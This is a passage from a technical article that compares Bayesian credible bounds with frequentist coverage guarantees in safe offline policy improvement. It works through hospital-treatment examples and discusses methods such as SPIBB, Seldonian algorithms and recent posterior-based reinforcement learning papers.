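The sets do worse than the bounds on p₃ alone because they give protection for any values the three states could have. Petrik and Russell consider this unnecessary. Once the log is fixed, the state values the method computes are fixed too, so a Bayesian needs a safe bound only for those values. A frequentist can't treat them as fixed, because another log would have produced other values.

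The set would now depend on the values, which themselves depend on the set. Their second algorithm deals with this by trial and error. It builds a set that is safe for a few candidate value functions, then computes the best policy and its values. If the set isn't safe for those values, the algorithm adds them to the candidates and tries again. This loop may never end, in which case the user can fall back on the larger credible sets.

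Behzadian and colleagues keep a set around the posterior mean but make it narrow in the direction that affects the return most. In their example, two common outcomes have a reward of 0.25 each and a rare one has a reward of −1. At 80% confidence, a set of the usual shape guarantees a return of only −0.06, while the reshaped one guarantees about 0.16.

### Using knowledge that isn't in the log

A flat prior adds little, so the argument for a Bayesian method is stronger when the user has prior knowledge. Petrik and Russell give an inventory example with five stock levels. With a separate Dirichlet distribution for each level, sales made when the shelf is full don't improve the estimate for a half-empty shelf. But a shopkeeper knows that stock falls by the amount customers buy. Petrik and Russell therefore model demand as normal with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and give that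 mean a normal prior centered on 3. Every sale then improves the estimate for every stock level. Behzadian and colleagues recommend such hierarchical models because they can generalize even when there are far fewer logged records than states.

A frequentist could also assume that demand is normally distributed. The prior adds less certain knowledge, for example that average demand is probably near 3 and almost certainly not 10.

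Prior knowledge matters most where the log has no data. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024) faced this problem in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, which studies the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System from the Vietnam War. The system turned 169 indicators for each region into 20 scores, then used fixed tables to combine these into a single security score from 1 to 5. Air Force commanders used this score when choosing targets, giving the lowest-scoring regions the highest priority. In the last quarter of 1969, they targeted 1,024 of 1,954 regions. Dell and Querubin had compared regions just above and just below the scoring thresholds, and found that the strikes increased insurgent activity and reduced civic engagement.

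Jia and colleagues asked whether data available at the time could have produced a better score. They kept the system's structure and changed only the tables. Their outcomes were measures of security, economic conditions and civic society from January 1970.

The old system was deterministic, so two regions with the same inputs always received the same score. The log therefore has no data on how a region would have fared with a different score and everything else unchanged. Importance sampling fails here because the baseline's probability for any other score is zero. Jia and colleagues instead used flexible Bayesian models to extrapolate from other regions, with the prior determining how outcomes may vary between regions. They say frequentist methods for this problem must search for the worst-case model and the best policy at the same time, which is difficult when both are complex.

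They also wanted to protect individual regions, because a policy can be better on average and still harm many people. Suppose a new policy improves outcomes by 4 units for half the population and lowers them by 2 units for the other half. The average gain is 1, so the policy isn't a failure in the sense of safe policy improvement. Their Average Conditional Risk is the share of the population in groups whose expected outcome is worse than under the baseline, which is 50% here. More data won't reduce it, because the harm is real and doesn't come from uncertainty.

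Since nobody knows the true effects, they take the posterior average of this risk and require

Σ (share of population in group x) × P( group x is worse off | D ) ≤ ε

Among the policies that satisfy this, they choose the one with the highest posterior expected value. The analyst can compute each group's benefit and probability of harm once from posterior draws, before searching for a policy. The sum is then linear in the policy, which avoids much of the difficulty of the percentile criterion. Unlike δ, which limits the probability that the policy is worse overall, ε limits the expected share of people in groups that lose out.

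The policies they learned rated most regions as more secure than the original system had, and gave less weight to military factors and more to economic, political and social ones. This fits Dell and Querubin's finding that the strikes were counterproductive. However, no one can now test the new scores. The estimated risk of giving a region a particular score also depends heavily on the prior when no similar region had received that score.

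### What δ means in decision theory

Bayesians also value the posterior because it supplies the probabilities that decision theory needs, which a confidence level does not. Someone who knows the utility of each outcome can weight it by its posterior probability and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

The Bayesian position gives the hospital a way to choose δ, which Neyman's theory left to the hospital's judgment. Suppose that adopting a worse policy is c times as bad as missing a better one, whatever the size of the difference. If the posterior probability of failure is p, adopting the policy has the lower expected loss when cp < 1 − p, or p < 1/(1 + c). A δ of 0.05 therefore makes sense if a wrong adoption is 19 times as bad as a missed improvement, and a δ of 0.001 if it is 999 times as bad.

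The same reasoning shows that decision theory doesn't, in general, recommend a credibility guarantee. In the earlier example of 20 trials, someone who only wants the highest expected success rate should adopt the new action after 11 successes. With the uniform prior, its expected success rate is then 12/22, or 54.5%, against 50% for the old one. But the posterior probability that the new action is worse is 33%, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires at least 14 successes before switching.

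The difference is larger in an example from Jia and colleagues. A treatment's effect has a normal posterior in each of two groups, with mean 10 and variance 100 in the first and mean 1 and variance 0.1 in the second. The probability of harm is about 16% in the first group and under 0.1% in the second. If the groups are equally large and ε is 0.05, the constraint rules out treating the first group, which accounts for ten-elevenths of the expected benefit. Someone who thinks that harm is much worse than a missed benefit may accept this. But a Bayesian would normally express that judgment in the loss function, which would also account for the size of the harm.

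### Bayesian methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods apply posteriors to larger problems, but their theorems are often about something other than a credibility guarantee. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) introduced SOReL (Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning), which trains a group of neural networks on the log and treats their disagreement as an approximate posterior over environments. It then looks for the policy with the highest average return across environments drawn from that posterior.

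Their first theorem limits the policy's regret, the amount by which its performance falls short of the best possible:

regret ≤ 2R_max × √( 1 − exp( −I / (1 − γ) ) )

Here R_max is the largest possible regret, and I is the posterior information loss, which measures how far the environments in the posterior are from the true one under the policy that makes this distance greatest. Because of the factor of 2, the bound is informative only when I is below about 0.29(1 − γ), or 0.003 when γ = 0.99. The definition of I includes the true environment, so the user has to estimate I from the log and doesn't have a certified limit.

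The second theorem is frequentist. It shows that regret, averaged over the datasets the true environment could produce, eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions. It assumes a well-behaved model and contains an unknown constant. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that such results have limited use in judging whether a particular dataset is large enough. Neither theorem includes a δ or a comparison with a baseline.

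SOReL estimates its policy's performance using the median return over simulated runs. In experiments by Fellows and colleagues, this estimate's average error was less than a quarter of that of a standard alternative. But a median is a poor safety limit. A policy with a return of 100 in nine runs out of ten and −1,000 in the tenth has a median return of 100 and an average of −10. They note that a more cautious user could choose a lower percentile.

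*Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)* (Chatterjee, 2026) stays closer to a credible bound. The method subtracts a multiple of the posterior standard deviation from each action's posterior mean value, so actions with little data are rated lower. It then uses these cautious values to improve the policy, while penalizing departures from the logged behavior.

Under the accompanying theorem, which covers problems with finitely many states and actions, a cautious calculation of this kind gives values no higher than the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ "over the dataset". That is a coverage guarantee, although the calculation starts from a Dirichlet posterior. The proof also treats the prior's imaginary observations as real. With ten state-action pairs, δ = 0.05 and a prior worth 1,000 observations for each pair, the formula puts the true transition probabilities within about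 0.11 of the posterior mean before any data are collected, but the actual distance could be as large as 2. Treating imaginary observations as real makes sense only if the prior is weak or environments are distributed according to the prior, and a guarantee for every environment can't assume the latter.

Chatterjee also gives a "monotone improvement" result, under which each update raises a lower bound on performance except for a possible loss due to the change in policy. The limit on that loss can exceed the highest possible total reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the total can't be more than 10, but the formula allows the bound to fall by 14 even when the policy's average divergence from its predecessor is at most 0.01, a small change.

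## The combined position: Bayesian bounds held to a repeated-sampling test

Some statisticians accept Bayesian reasoning but still want to know how often it goes wrong. They think the hospital should rely on a credible bound only if the method that produced it would also rarely be wrong if the log were collected many times. The hospital would use the posterior to judge the policy and check the model and prior by their error rate over those repeated logs.

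### Calibrated Bayes

This view is called calibrated Bayes, and Donald Rubin argued for it in a 1984 paper, following work by George Box. Little (2006) recommended it to statisticians in general in *Calibrated Bayes*, arguing that inferences under a model should be Bayesian but that frequentist ideas should help to assess the model. He thinks frequentist theory works well for evaluating procedures but has no general method for producing them. Bayes' rule is such a method, but its answer depends on the prior.

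One of Little's examples has seven measurements with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% interval for the true mean is 1 ± 0.92. If the instrument's true standard deviation is known to be 1.5, the interval widens to 1 ± 1.11. If the experimenter knows only that the true standard deviation is greater than 1.5, the Bayesian interval widens again, to 1 ± 1.45. The frequentist can go back to 1 ± 0.92, which still has exact 95% coverage but is narrower than the interval for a more precise instrument. Little knows of no interval with exact coverage that properly accounts for the extra information.

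Rubin restated his position in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* (2019). He points out that the origin of a procedure does not affect how often it errs, even if the idea came from "some amazing dream". He therefore argues that statisticians should use Bayesian models to create procedures, then evaluate them by frequentist methods in realistic situations more general than those the models assume.

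Rubin's standard is looser than a coverage guarantee, which must hold in every allowed environment, realistic or not. The 14-success rule from the 20-trial example has an error rate of up to 5.8%, so it breaks a 5% guarantee, but a calibrated Bayesian might well accept it.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

With enough data, the two kinds of bound usually agree anyway. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions for this. For a single unknown θ and n independent observations, it says that the posterior approaches a normal distribution:

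θ | D ≈ Normal( θ̂, 1 / (n I(θ₀)) )

Here θ₀ is the true value and θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. I(θ₀) is the Fisher information, which measures how well one observation distinguishes θ₀ from nearby values. As n grows, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event shrinks to zero. The 95% lower credible bound is then close to θ̂ − 1.645/√(n I(θ₀)), which doesn't depend on the prior and is also the standard large-sample confidence bound.

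The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of unknown parameters stays fixed as the data grow.
- The model includes the true environment, and θ₀ isn't at the edge of its possible range.
- The data can distinguish θ₀ from every other value, and the likelihood varies smoothly with θ, with positive Fisher information.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around θ₀.

In policy improvement, the log must also keep gaining examples of every action that matters, because the Fisher information about an untried action is zero. The policy must be fixed in advance too, since the theorem doesn't cover a policy picked because it looked good in the same data.

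The theorem doesn't give the amount of data that is enough. The table below extends the example of 20 trials to larger logs and adds a second, optimistic prior, equivalent to 40 earlier trials with 30 successes. Each error rate is the chance of adopting the new action when its success rate is just below one half.

| Trials | Successes needed, uniform prior | Error rate | Successes needed, optimistic prior | Error rate |
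|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 5.8% | 7 | 94% |
| 200 | 112 | 5.2% | 103 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 1,037 | 5.1% | 1,028 | 11% |
| 200,000 | 100,368 | 5.0% | 100,358 | 5.5% |

The optimistic prior lowers the threshold by 7 to 10 successes, whatever the size of the log. As the log grows, the standard deviation of the number of successes rises from about 2 to about 224, so this reduction matters less. But even with 2,000 trials, the error rate is more than double the limit.

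The agreement also holds only for confidence bounds that are close to exact. For yes-or-no outcomes with a success rate near one half, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts a margin about 49% larger than the normal approximation does, and more data doesn't change that ratio.

### Priors chosen to match

A Bayesian can choose a prior that makes the two bounds agree with less data. *calibrated bayes inference*, a note on Little's website, describes the general idea as choosing the model carefully so that the inferences have good frequency properties. A matching prior is one whose credible bounds have the stated coverage, either exactly or with an error that shrinks unusually fast as the data grow.

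A frequentist gets the interval 1 ± 0.92 from the t distribution, and a Bayesian gets exactly the same interval from a prior density proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the unknown standard deviation. For problems with one unknown, θ, a common choice is Jeffreys's prior, whose density is proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. In 1963, Welch and Peers showed that with this prior and continuous data, the coverage error of a one-sided bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With most priors it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

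In the example of 20 trials, a prior density proportional to 1/θ makes the lower credible bound equal to the exact confidence bound. After 14 successes, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 14 and 7, and the posterior probability that θ is below one half is 5.8%. This equals the chance of at least 14 successes when θ is one half. Both lower bounds are 0.492, so the Bayesian now keeps the old action too.

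This prior would be hard to defend as anyone's opinion, though. It puts infinite weight near θ = 0, as if the new action almost certainly never worked, and it gives no usable posterior if the log has no successes. A hospital that wanted an upper bound on θ would need a different prior, with density proportional to 1/(1 − θ). Jeffreys's prior also depends on the study's design. It changes if the researchers planned to stop after a fixed number of successes instead of a fixed number of trials, although neither plan is evidence about whether the treatment works.

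Matching is even harder in a Markov decision process with many unknown probabilities. The quantity of interest is the difference in performance between two policies, and a prior that matches for one candidate policy generally won't match for another.

### Searching with a prior and testing without one

A simpler way to combine the two approaches is to use a prior for the search and a frequentist test for the decision. The 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues allows this because its held-out test limits failures however the candidate was chosen. Their own search picks the policy with the best predicted performance among those predicted to pass the test. With few trajectories, it tends to find policies that look excellent in the search data but then fail the test. To prevent this, they restrict the search to mixtures of the baseline and a new policy, and use cross-validation to decide how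 far to move from the baseline. A sensible prior could serve the same purpose by making the search discount unusually good results from a handful of patients.

Suppose a hospital's baseline treatment succeeds half the time and there are two new treatments. Treatment A's true success rate is 70% and treatment B's is 40%. The log has 100 trials of each, of which the search uses 20 and the test keeps 80. An exact 5% test then requires at least 48 successes in the 80 trials. If the search picks A, A passes in about 98% of logs. If a bad prior makes the search pick B, B passes in about 0.03% of them. With the bad prior, the hospital therefore nearly always keeps its old treatment and misses a gain of 20 percentage points, but it very rarely switches to a worse one.

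Without the held-out test, the bad prior could lead the hospital to wrongly adopt B more often. Suppose B's true success rate is just below one half, and the hospital applies the optimistic prior from the table to all 100 trials. It will adopt B after 50 or more successes, which happens in about 54% of logs. With the test, it would adopt B in at most 5% of logs, whatever the prior.

Passing the test doesn't give the hospital a credibility guarantee. To get both guarantees, the hospital can also compute the posterior probability of failure from the whole log, and adopt the policy only if it passes the test and this probability is at most δ. The extra condition can only reduce the number of adoptions, so the coverage guarantee still holds, but the hospital will miss more improvements than it would with either condition alone.

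### Checking a Bayesian method by simulation

Rubin proposed checking the method, whereas a held-out test checks only one policy. The usual way to check a method is to simulate many logs from an environment where the right answer is known. Jia and colleagues did this for the Bayesian method they applied to the Hamlet Evaluation System. Their simulation tests ε, the limit on the share of people in groups that lose out, not δ.

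Each simulated person has two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Treatment raises the person's expected outcome by 2|x₁x₂| if both characteristics are positive and lowers it by the same amount otherwise, so it helps a quarter of the population. The method can treat only people on one side of a straight line, so it cannot treat exactly the quarter who benefit. It can still treat everyone with x₁ + x₂ > 1, which harms nobody and achieves five-sixths of the possible gain.

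Jia and colleagues used logs of 50, 100, 200 and 500 people and gave the outcomes a noise standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3. Treatment benefits the people it helps by 0.5 on average, which is very hard to detect in the smallest, noisiest logs. A log of 50 contains about 12 of these people, half of them treated, so at the highest noise level the standard error of a simple comparison of treated and untreated people is about 1.7. With 500 people, it is still about 0.54.

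In the runs with overlap, a coin flip decided who received treatment, and the baseline was to treat nobody. As Jia and colleagues loosened ε, the true share of people harmed rose, then levelled off at the share for a policy chosen with no limit. The share harmed was higher with smaller logs and noisier outcomes. They hadn't designed the limit to improve the average outcome, but with ε around 0.05 the average was better than with no limit, especially in small or noisy logs, because the method changed treatment only where the evidence was fairly strong.

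In the runs without overlap, the log came from a fixed rule that treated people only if x₁ was above 0.5. The log therefore had no treated people below that threshold and no untreated people above it, so estimates for those missing cases depended on the prior. These runs used 200 people and the highest noise. Jia and colleagues tried three levels of prior strength and three of prior smoothness, meaning how slowly the treatment effect may change from one kind of person to another. Smoother and stronger priors led to more extrapolation and more people harmed. Smoother priors also generally led to worse average outcomes, except when ε was small.

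They repeated the simulation 2,000 times and looked at the 90th percentile of the share harmed as well as the average. The percentile is closer to what a frequentist wants, since an average can hide a minority of logs that lead to very bad policies. Both measures followed the same pattern, so a tighter ε leads to less actual harm in this environment. A coverage guarantee would still need a proof that the share harmed stays below ε for nearly all logs from every allowed environment.

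### One confidence set for both readings

Such proofs exist for some Bayesian methods. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, study an algorithm that collects its own data. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws one environment from the posterior and follows the best policy for that environment. They prove that, under any prior, its total regret grows at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. One step of the proof also applies to fixed logs.

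They build a confidence set of environments from the data alone. An environment belongs to the set if its transition probabilities and average rewards are close to those in the data, and if it correctly predicts the average value of the next state under that environment's own best policy. For a given candidate environment, these state values don't change with the data, so an ordinary concentration inequality applies to them, unlike the state values that Petrik and Russell's method computes from the data.

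For every fixed environment, the chance that the set ever excludes it during K episodes is at most 1/(4K), or 0.025% for 1,000 episodes. This is a coverage statement. Now suppose the true environment is drawn from the prior. Given the data, it then has the same distribution as a random draw from the posterior. The set depends only on the data, so it is equally likely to exclude either of them. The coverage statement therefore also limits how often a posterior draw falls outside the set.

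The limit on posterior draws is an average over the logs expected under the prior, so it may not hold for the log observed. It also fails if the prior is wrong, whereas the coverage statement doesn't depend on the prior. The hospital can therefore check its prior by comparing the two. If 40% of its posterior draws fall outside a set that excludes the true environment at most 1% of the time, either the log is very unusual or the prior is badly wrong.

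### Results that hold only on average

Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, warns against reading an average over a prior as a guarantee for each environment. The paper is about learning from a small log and data from related tasks, as when a hospital also uses records from other hospitals. Guo proves that if the model and prior are correct, the extra information can't increase the expected squared error of the Bayesian estimate. But this expectation is over the prior as well as the data, so the error can still increase in a particular environment.

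Guo's formula for a fixed truth illustrates this. Suppose a new policy's advantage has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the hospital has one measurement of it with noise variance 4. Borrowed data reduce the noise variance to 1. The expected squared error, averaged over the prior, falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If the true advantage is 2, the error falls from 2.72 to 1.25. But if the true advantage is 0, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.25, because the prior mean was already correct and the better data move the estimate further from it.

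Failure rates can differ in the same way. In the 20-trial example, the 14-success rule fails about 0.3% of the time when averaged over the uniform prior, but 5.8% of the time when θ is just below one half.

The method chooses actions using cautious scores, each equal to the posterior mean minus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. Guo similarly cautions that these scores are valid lower confidence bounds only under additional calibration conditions. The simulations use a multiple of 0.75, which would give only a 77% lower credible bound even if the posterior were exactly normal and correct.

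### Objections from both sides

A strict Bayesian sees no need for these checks, because the posterior already takes account of the whole log and the other logs that could have been collected never existed. Little's example is a clinical trial in which researchers look at the results several times before the end. A frequentist must adjust the test for these looks, but a Bayesian needn't, because they don't change the final data or the posterior.

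A Bayesian can also object that the result of a held-out test depends on which trials are randomly chosen for it. Suppose treatment A succeeded in 60 of its 100 trials. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that it is worse than the baseline is 2.3%. But if the hospital tests A on 80 of those trials chosen at random, A reaches the required 48 successes in only about 60% of the possible splits, so two hospitals with identical logs could make opposite decisions.

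Draper (2006), himself a Bayesian, answers the strict Bayesian in *Coherence and calibration*. He wants his beliefs to be coherent, or internally consistent, but notes that coherence doesn't guarantee a good answer to a real question, because a coherent Bayesian can use an extremely strong prior. The optimistic prior in the table is coherent, yet with 20 trials it leads to the wrong decision 94% of the time when θ is just below one half. The complaint about random splits is fair, but it is a reason to use a better frequentist test and doesn't show that error rates are irrelevant.

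Strict frequentists object that a simulation covers only the environments someone thought to simulate. This isn't a problem in the 20-trial example, because the error rate is highest just below one half and checking there is enough. But a Markov decision process with 20 states and two actions has 760 free transition probabilities. Trying only two values for each would take more than 10²²⁸ simulated environments, and nobody knows in advance which is the worst. Simulations are also imprecise. With 2,000 runs and a true error rate of 5%, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the results can't reliably distinguish 5% from 5.5%.

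The held-out test avoids this objection, since its proof covers every allowed environment. But it helps little when the baseline never took the candidate's actions, as in the Hamlet data. There, an importance-sampling test would give zero weight to any region whose score changed, so its estimate for a new policy could never exceed the baseline's on the same records. The hospital's prior matters most in cases like this, where a held-out test can't check the result.

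## What one guarantee implies about the other

A held-out test and a posterior can lead to different conclusions about a policy, but they are mathematically linked. In the earlier table of environments (columns) and datasets (rows), coverage limits the failures in each column, and credibility limits the failures in each row. Every failure cell is in one column and one row, so the weighted total is the same whether the analyst sums by column or by row.

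### Adding up the table in two ways

Take any method and any prior. The probability of a particular environment together with a particular dataset is the prior weight of M times the probability that M produces D. By Bayes' rule, it is also the overall probability of D times the posterior probability of M:

P(M) · P(D | M) = P(D) · P(M | D)

Here P(D) is the probability of the dataset averaged over the prior. Adding up both sides over all the failure cells gives

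Σ P(M) · P_D[ failure | M ] = Σ P(D) · P_M[ failure | D ]

where the left-hand sum runs over environments and the right-hand sum over datasets. The frequentist failure rate, averaged over environments, therefore equals the posterior failure probability, averaged over datasets.

The 20-trial example with a uniform prior confirms this. Under that prior, every number of successes from 0 to 20 has the same probability, 1/21. A switch happens after 14 or more successes, and the posterior failure probabilities for those results add up to 5.7%. Dividing by 21 gives 0.27%, which matches the average failure rate of about 0.3% given earlier.

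A coverage guarantee is equivalent to an average posterior failure probability of at most δ under every prior. The guarantee keeps the failure rate at or below δ in every environment, so the failure rate averaged over any prior is also at most δ, and this equals the average posterior failure probability. Conversely, if the bound holds under every prior, it holds for a prior that puts all its weight on one environment, where the average is just the failure rate in that environment.

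The average posterior failure probability across datasets doesn't determine its value for the hospital's actual log, but Markov's inequality gives a weak limit. If a nonnegative quantity averages at most δ, it reaches a level t or higher with probability at most δ/t, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above δ. With δ = 0.05, at most 10% of datasets, weighted by the prior, can leave a posterior failure probability of 50% or more. For a posterior failure probability of 5% or more, the inequality gives no limit because δ/t is 100%.

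The 10% is a share of all logs, so the share among those that lead to a switch can be much larger.

### Fifteen successes with a pessimistic prior

Suppose most new treatments are worse than the baseline, which succeeds half the time, as before. The hospital's prior gives a 95% probability that the new action succeeds 45% of the time and a 5% probability that it succeeds 60% of the time. The log contains 15 successes in 20 trials, the fewest that pass the exact 5% test.

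The chance of exactly 15 successes is 0.49% if the success rate is 0.45 and 7.46% if it is 0.60. The result therefore favors the better rate by about 15 to 1, but the prior favored the worse rate by 19 to 1. The posterior probability that the new action is worse is

0.95 × 0.0049 / (0.95 × 0.0049 + 0.05 × 0.0746) = 0.555

or about 55%. The hospital has a policy that passed a 5% test and is more likely than not to be a mistake.

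The test still meets its guarantee. If the success rate is 0.45, the test wrongly adopts the action in 0.64% of logs, and if the rate is 0.60, adopting the action isn't a failure. The table lists every result that leads the test to adopt the action.

| Successes in 20 trials | Probability of this result under the prior | Posterior probability that the new action is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.84% | 55.5% |
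| 16 | 0.29% | 40.5% |
| 17 | 0.08% | 27.1% |
| 18 | 0.02% | 16.8% |
| 19 | 0.003% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 5.7% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each row and adding the products gives 0.61%, which is 95% of 0.64%, as the identity requires. Markov's limit also holds easily, since only 0.84% of logs give a posterior failure probability above one half. But the test recommends a switch in only 1.24% of logs, and 49% of those switches are mistakes.

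With this prior, the posterior failure probability is 5.7% even after 20 successes in 20 trials. A hospital that used it and wanted a credibility guarantee at δ = 0.05 would therefore have to keep the baseline however many of the 20 trials succeeded. With the uniform prior, the posterior failure probability after 15 successes was 1.3%, and the coverage guarantee is compatible with both figures.

A frequentist may ask where the 95% comes from. If it comes from records of many similar treatments, it is a frequency, and a frequentist can accept the whole calculation, including the conclusion that about half of the switches will be mistakes. If it is one manager's opinion, a regulator need not share it. Either way, the 5% limit on the test does not give the probability that this treatment is worse.

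### From credibility to coverage

If a method keeps the posterior failure probability at or below δ for every possible dataset, its failure rate averaged over the prior is at most δ, but its failure rate in a particular environment can be much higher. For example, with δ = 0.05, the environments in which it fails at least half the time can have a combined prior weight of up to 10%, by Markov's inequality.

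The optimistic prior from the earlier table is an extreme case. With 20 trials, its failure rate reaches 94%, but the prior gives a total probability of less than 0.1% to values of θ below one half, so the average failure rate is also below 0.1%. The credibility guarantee and the bound on the average failure rate both hold, but the average gives almost no weight to the environments where failure is possible.

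A hospital can't solve this by demanding a credibility guarantee under every prior, because only a method that always keeps the baseline would meet that demand. Someone who is certain that the new action is worse will still be certain after seeing any log.

If an analyst computes the posterior for one log and never decides what to do with other logs, the method is incomplete and has no failure rate, so even an average failure rate is undefined.

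Some simulation studies estimate the quantity in the identity without mentioning a prior. Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and, in their Random MDPs benchmark, generated a new environment for every run. The share of those runs that fail estimates a failure rate averaged over environments, with the random generator acting as the prior. A low share doesn't establish coverage, because the method might still fail nearly always in a rare type of environment. It doesn't establish credibility for a particular log either. Their Wet Chicken benchmark uses the same environment in every run, so repeated runs estimate the failure rate in that environment.

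### SPIBB's goal and its proof

The two guarantees have different consequences, so it matters which one a theorem proves. In the 2019 version of their paper on baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues set out a goal that is explicitly Bayesian. They want the policy with the highest posterior expected performance, subject to

P_M[ ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ | D ] ≥ 1 − δ

This is a credibility guarantee with some slack. An ambiguity set around the observed transition frequencies replaces the constraint to make the problem manageable. The algorithm uses those frequencies as its estimates and has no prior.

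The proof of their safety theorem relies on a proposition from Petrik and colleagues about how far the observed frequencies can be from the true probabilities. For one action in one state, take N samples from the true transition distribution. An inequality due to Weissman and others limits the chance that the absolute differences add up to ε or more:

P_D[ total difference ≥ ε ] ≤ (2^S − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2)

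where S is the number of states. Petrik and colleagues choose ε so that this chance is at most δ divided by the number of state-action pairs. Adding up over the pairs, the ambiguity set misses the true environment in at most a fraction δ of datasets. Laroche and colleagues do the same, with a slightly larger radius because they also estimate the rewards.

The rest of their proof is algebra. If the estimates are within ε of the truth, a policy's performance in the estimated environment differs from its true performance by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ), where V_max is a limit on the size of the total reward. Applying this to both the new policy and the baseline gives the largest possible shortfall:

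ζ = 4εV_max/(1 − γ) − (estimated improvement over the baseline)

In this argument, only the samples are random and the true environment is fixed. The theorem therefore supports a coverage guarantee, but the proof does not establish the credibility constraint that uses the same δ. Laroche and colleagues write that importance sampling "provides frequentist bounds, while SPIBB provides Bayesian bounds", but their proof makes SPIBB's bound frequentist too.

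The meaning of ζ also changes. In the stated goal it is a tolerance that the user chooses, but in the theorem it depends on the log through the estimated improvement, so the theorem limits how often the true shortfall exceeds a number that varies from log to log. The sampling argument also has a small gap, because Petrik and colleagues' proposition treats the number of samples for each action as fixed in advance, but in a log of the baseline's decisions that number is random. Allowing for every possible count would close the gap but make ε slightly larger.

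The averaging identity shows that the frequentist guarantee implies the Bayesian one only on average over datasets. For any prior, the average posterior probability that the shortfall exceeds ζ is at most δ. To prove the Bayesian constraint for the observed dataset, Laroche and colleagues would need a set that contains enough posterior probability, like the credible sets of Petrik and Russell.

Changing the goal to match the proof is simpler. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) state the SPIBB criterion for the true environment instead of a random one and leave out the posterior. They keep the same δ and don't comment on the change, although two of them co-wrote the original SPIBB paper.

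Their own theorem is for users who must estimate the baseline from the log. It raises the limit on the probability of failure from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ covers errors in the estimated baseline. With δ = 0.05 and δ′ = 0.01, for example, the limit is 7%. The extra terms come from a concentration inequality for randomly drawn trajectories, so this part of the argument is frequentist.

Simão and colleagues apply the safety guarantee as if the estimated baseline had produced the observed log, because it makes that log more probable than the true baseline does. The proof needs a further argument here, because a coverage guarantee is about repeated logs from a baseline that doesn't depend on them. The estimated baseline changes with each log, and fitting one log well doesn't make up for that.

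In their experiments, Laroche and colleagues also treated δ as a setting to tune. They tried several values for a rival importance-sampling method and reported the one that performed best, 0.9. As an error limit, this value would allow the method to fail in 90% of logs.

### Confidence in a policy that passed

In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues use the word "safe" for both algorithms and policies. For an algorithm, safety means a coverage guarantee, which follows from their theorem on the truncated bound. A policy is safe if they can ensure "with confidence 1 − δ" that its performance is at least ρ₋. They describe this as "a statement about our belief concerning that policy given the observed data".

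The theorem supports the belief only if "confidence" has Neyman's meaning of how often the method errs, not a 95% degree of belief. In the example with the pessimistic prior, the new action passes a valid 5% test, yet the hospital should be about 45% sure that it is better. Thomas and colleagues also promise in their abstract "probabilistic guarantees about the quality of each policy that it proposes". But the theorem limits how often the method errs across all runs, not just among those that propose a policy, and in the same example 49% of the proposed policies are worse than the baseline.

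A similar slip occurs in software documentation. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C* fits a straight line to 1,000 simulated data points while keeping its mean squared error between 1.25 and 2.0, with δ = 0.1 for each limit. The line passes the safety test, and the tutorial concludes that its actual error on future data will be in this range "with high probability". The test instead limits the chance that the algorithm returns a line whose error is outside the range. A line can't break both limits at once, so this chance is at most 10%, though the bound is approximate because the tutorial uses Student's t-test.

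In this case anyone can work out the true error, because the tutorial gives the formula for the data. Each y equals x plus noise, and both x and the noise have variance 1. The fitted line in the sample output has an intercept of 0.169 and a slope of 0.174, so its true mean squared error is

1 + 0.169² + (1 − 0.174)² = 1.71

The line satisfies both limits with certainty, and the frequentist probability of at least 90% never applied to it. With real data, nobody would know the true error, and assigning this line a probability would require a prior.

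### What δ means in papers from 2025 and 2026

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses δ as an error rate over repeated datasets in its claim, its bound and its experiment. Its method can decline to choose an action for some people and give them the baseline's action instead. Like the 2015 algorithm, the method tests its proposed policy with a lower confidence bound on held-out data. Its failure rate stayed at or below 0.05 in more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data.

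Haroon and Fleming also use δ as an error rate. The formula that limits their false certificates also gives the chance of certifying a good selection, which approaches 1 as the labeled sample grows. Neither calculation uses a prior.

The meaning is less clear in Engelen and colleagues' work, which makes SPIBB more efficient by pooling data from actions known to have the same transition probabilities. They argue that SPIBB's proof still holds because pooling merges identical random experiments. This coverage argument supports their guarantee when they use a concentration inequality to decide how many examples an action needs.

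*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) gives a tighter formula. It rewrites each action as a chain of two-way branches, so that each branch has only one unknown probability. The formula takes its margin of error from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to N/2 + 1, where N is the number of examples. With a uniform prior, this is exactly the posterior for a branch that went each way N/2 times. The margin therefore gives a credible interval, whose frequentist coverage can be lower than its stated level.

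A coverage guarantee needs a margin that is valid for every true probability, and the margin in the 20-trial example is not. With 5% in each tail, that margin is about 0.17. If the true probability is one half, the observed frequency is off by more than 0.17 when there are at least 14 successes or at most 6, which happens in 11.5% of logs instead of the intended 10%. In practice the tails are much smaller and other parts of the formula are very cautious, so the overall failure rate may well stay below δ.

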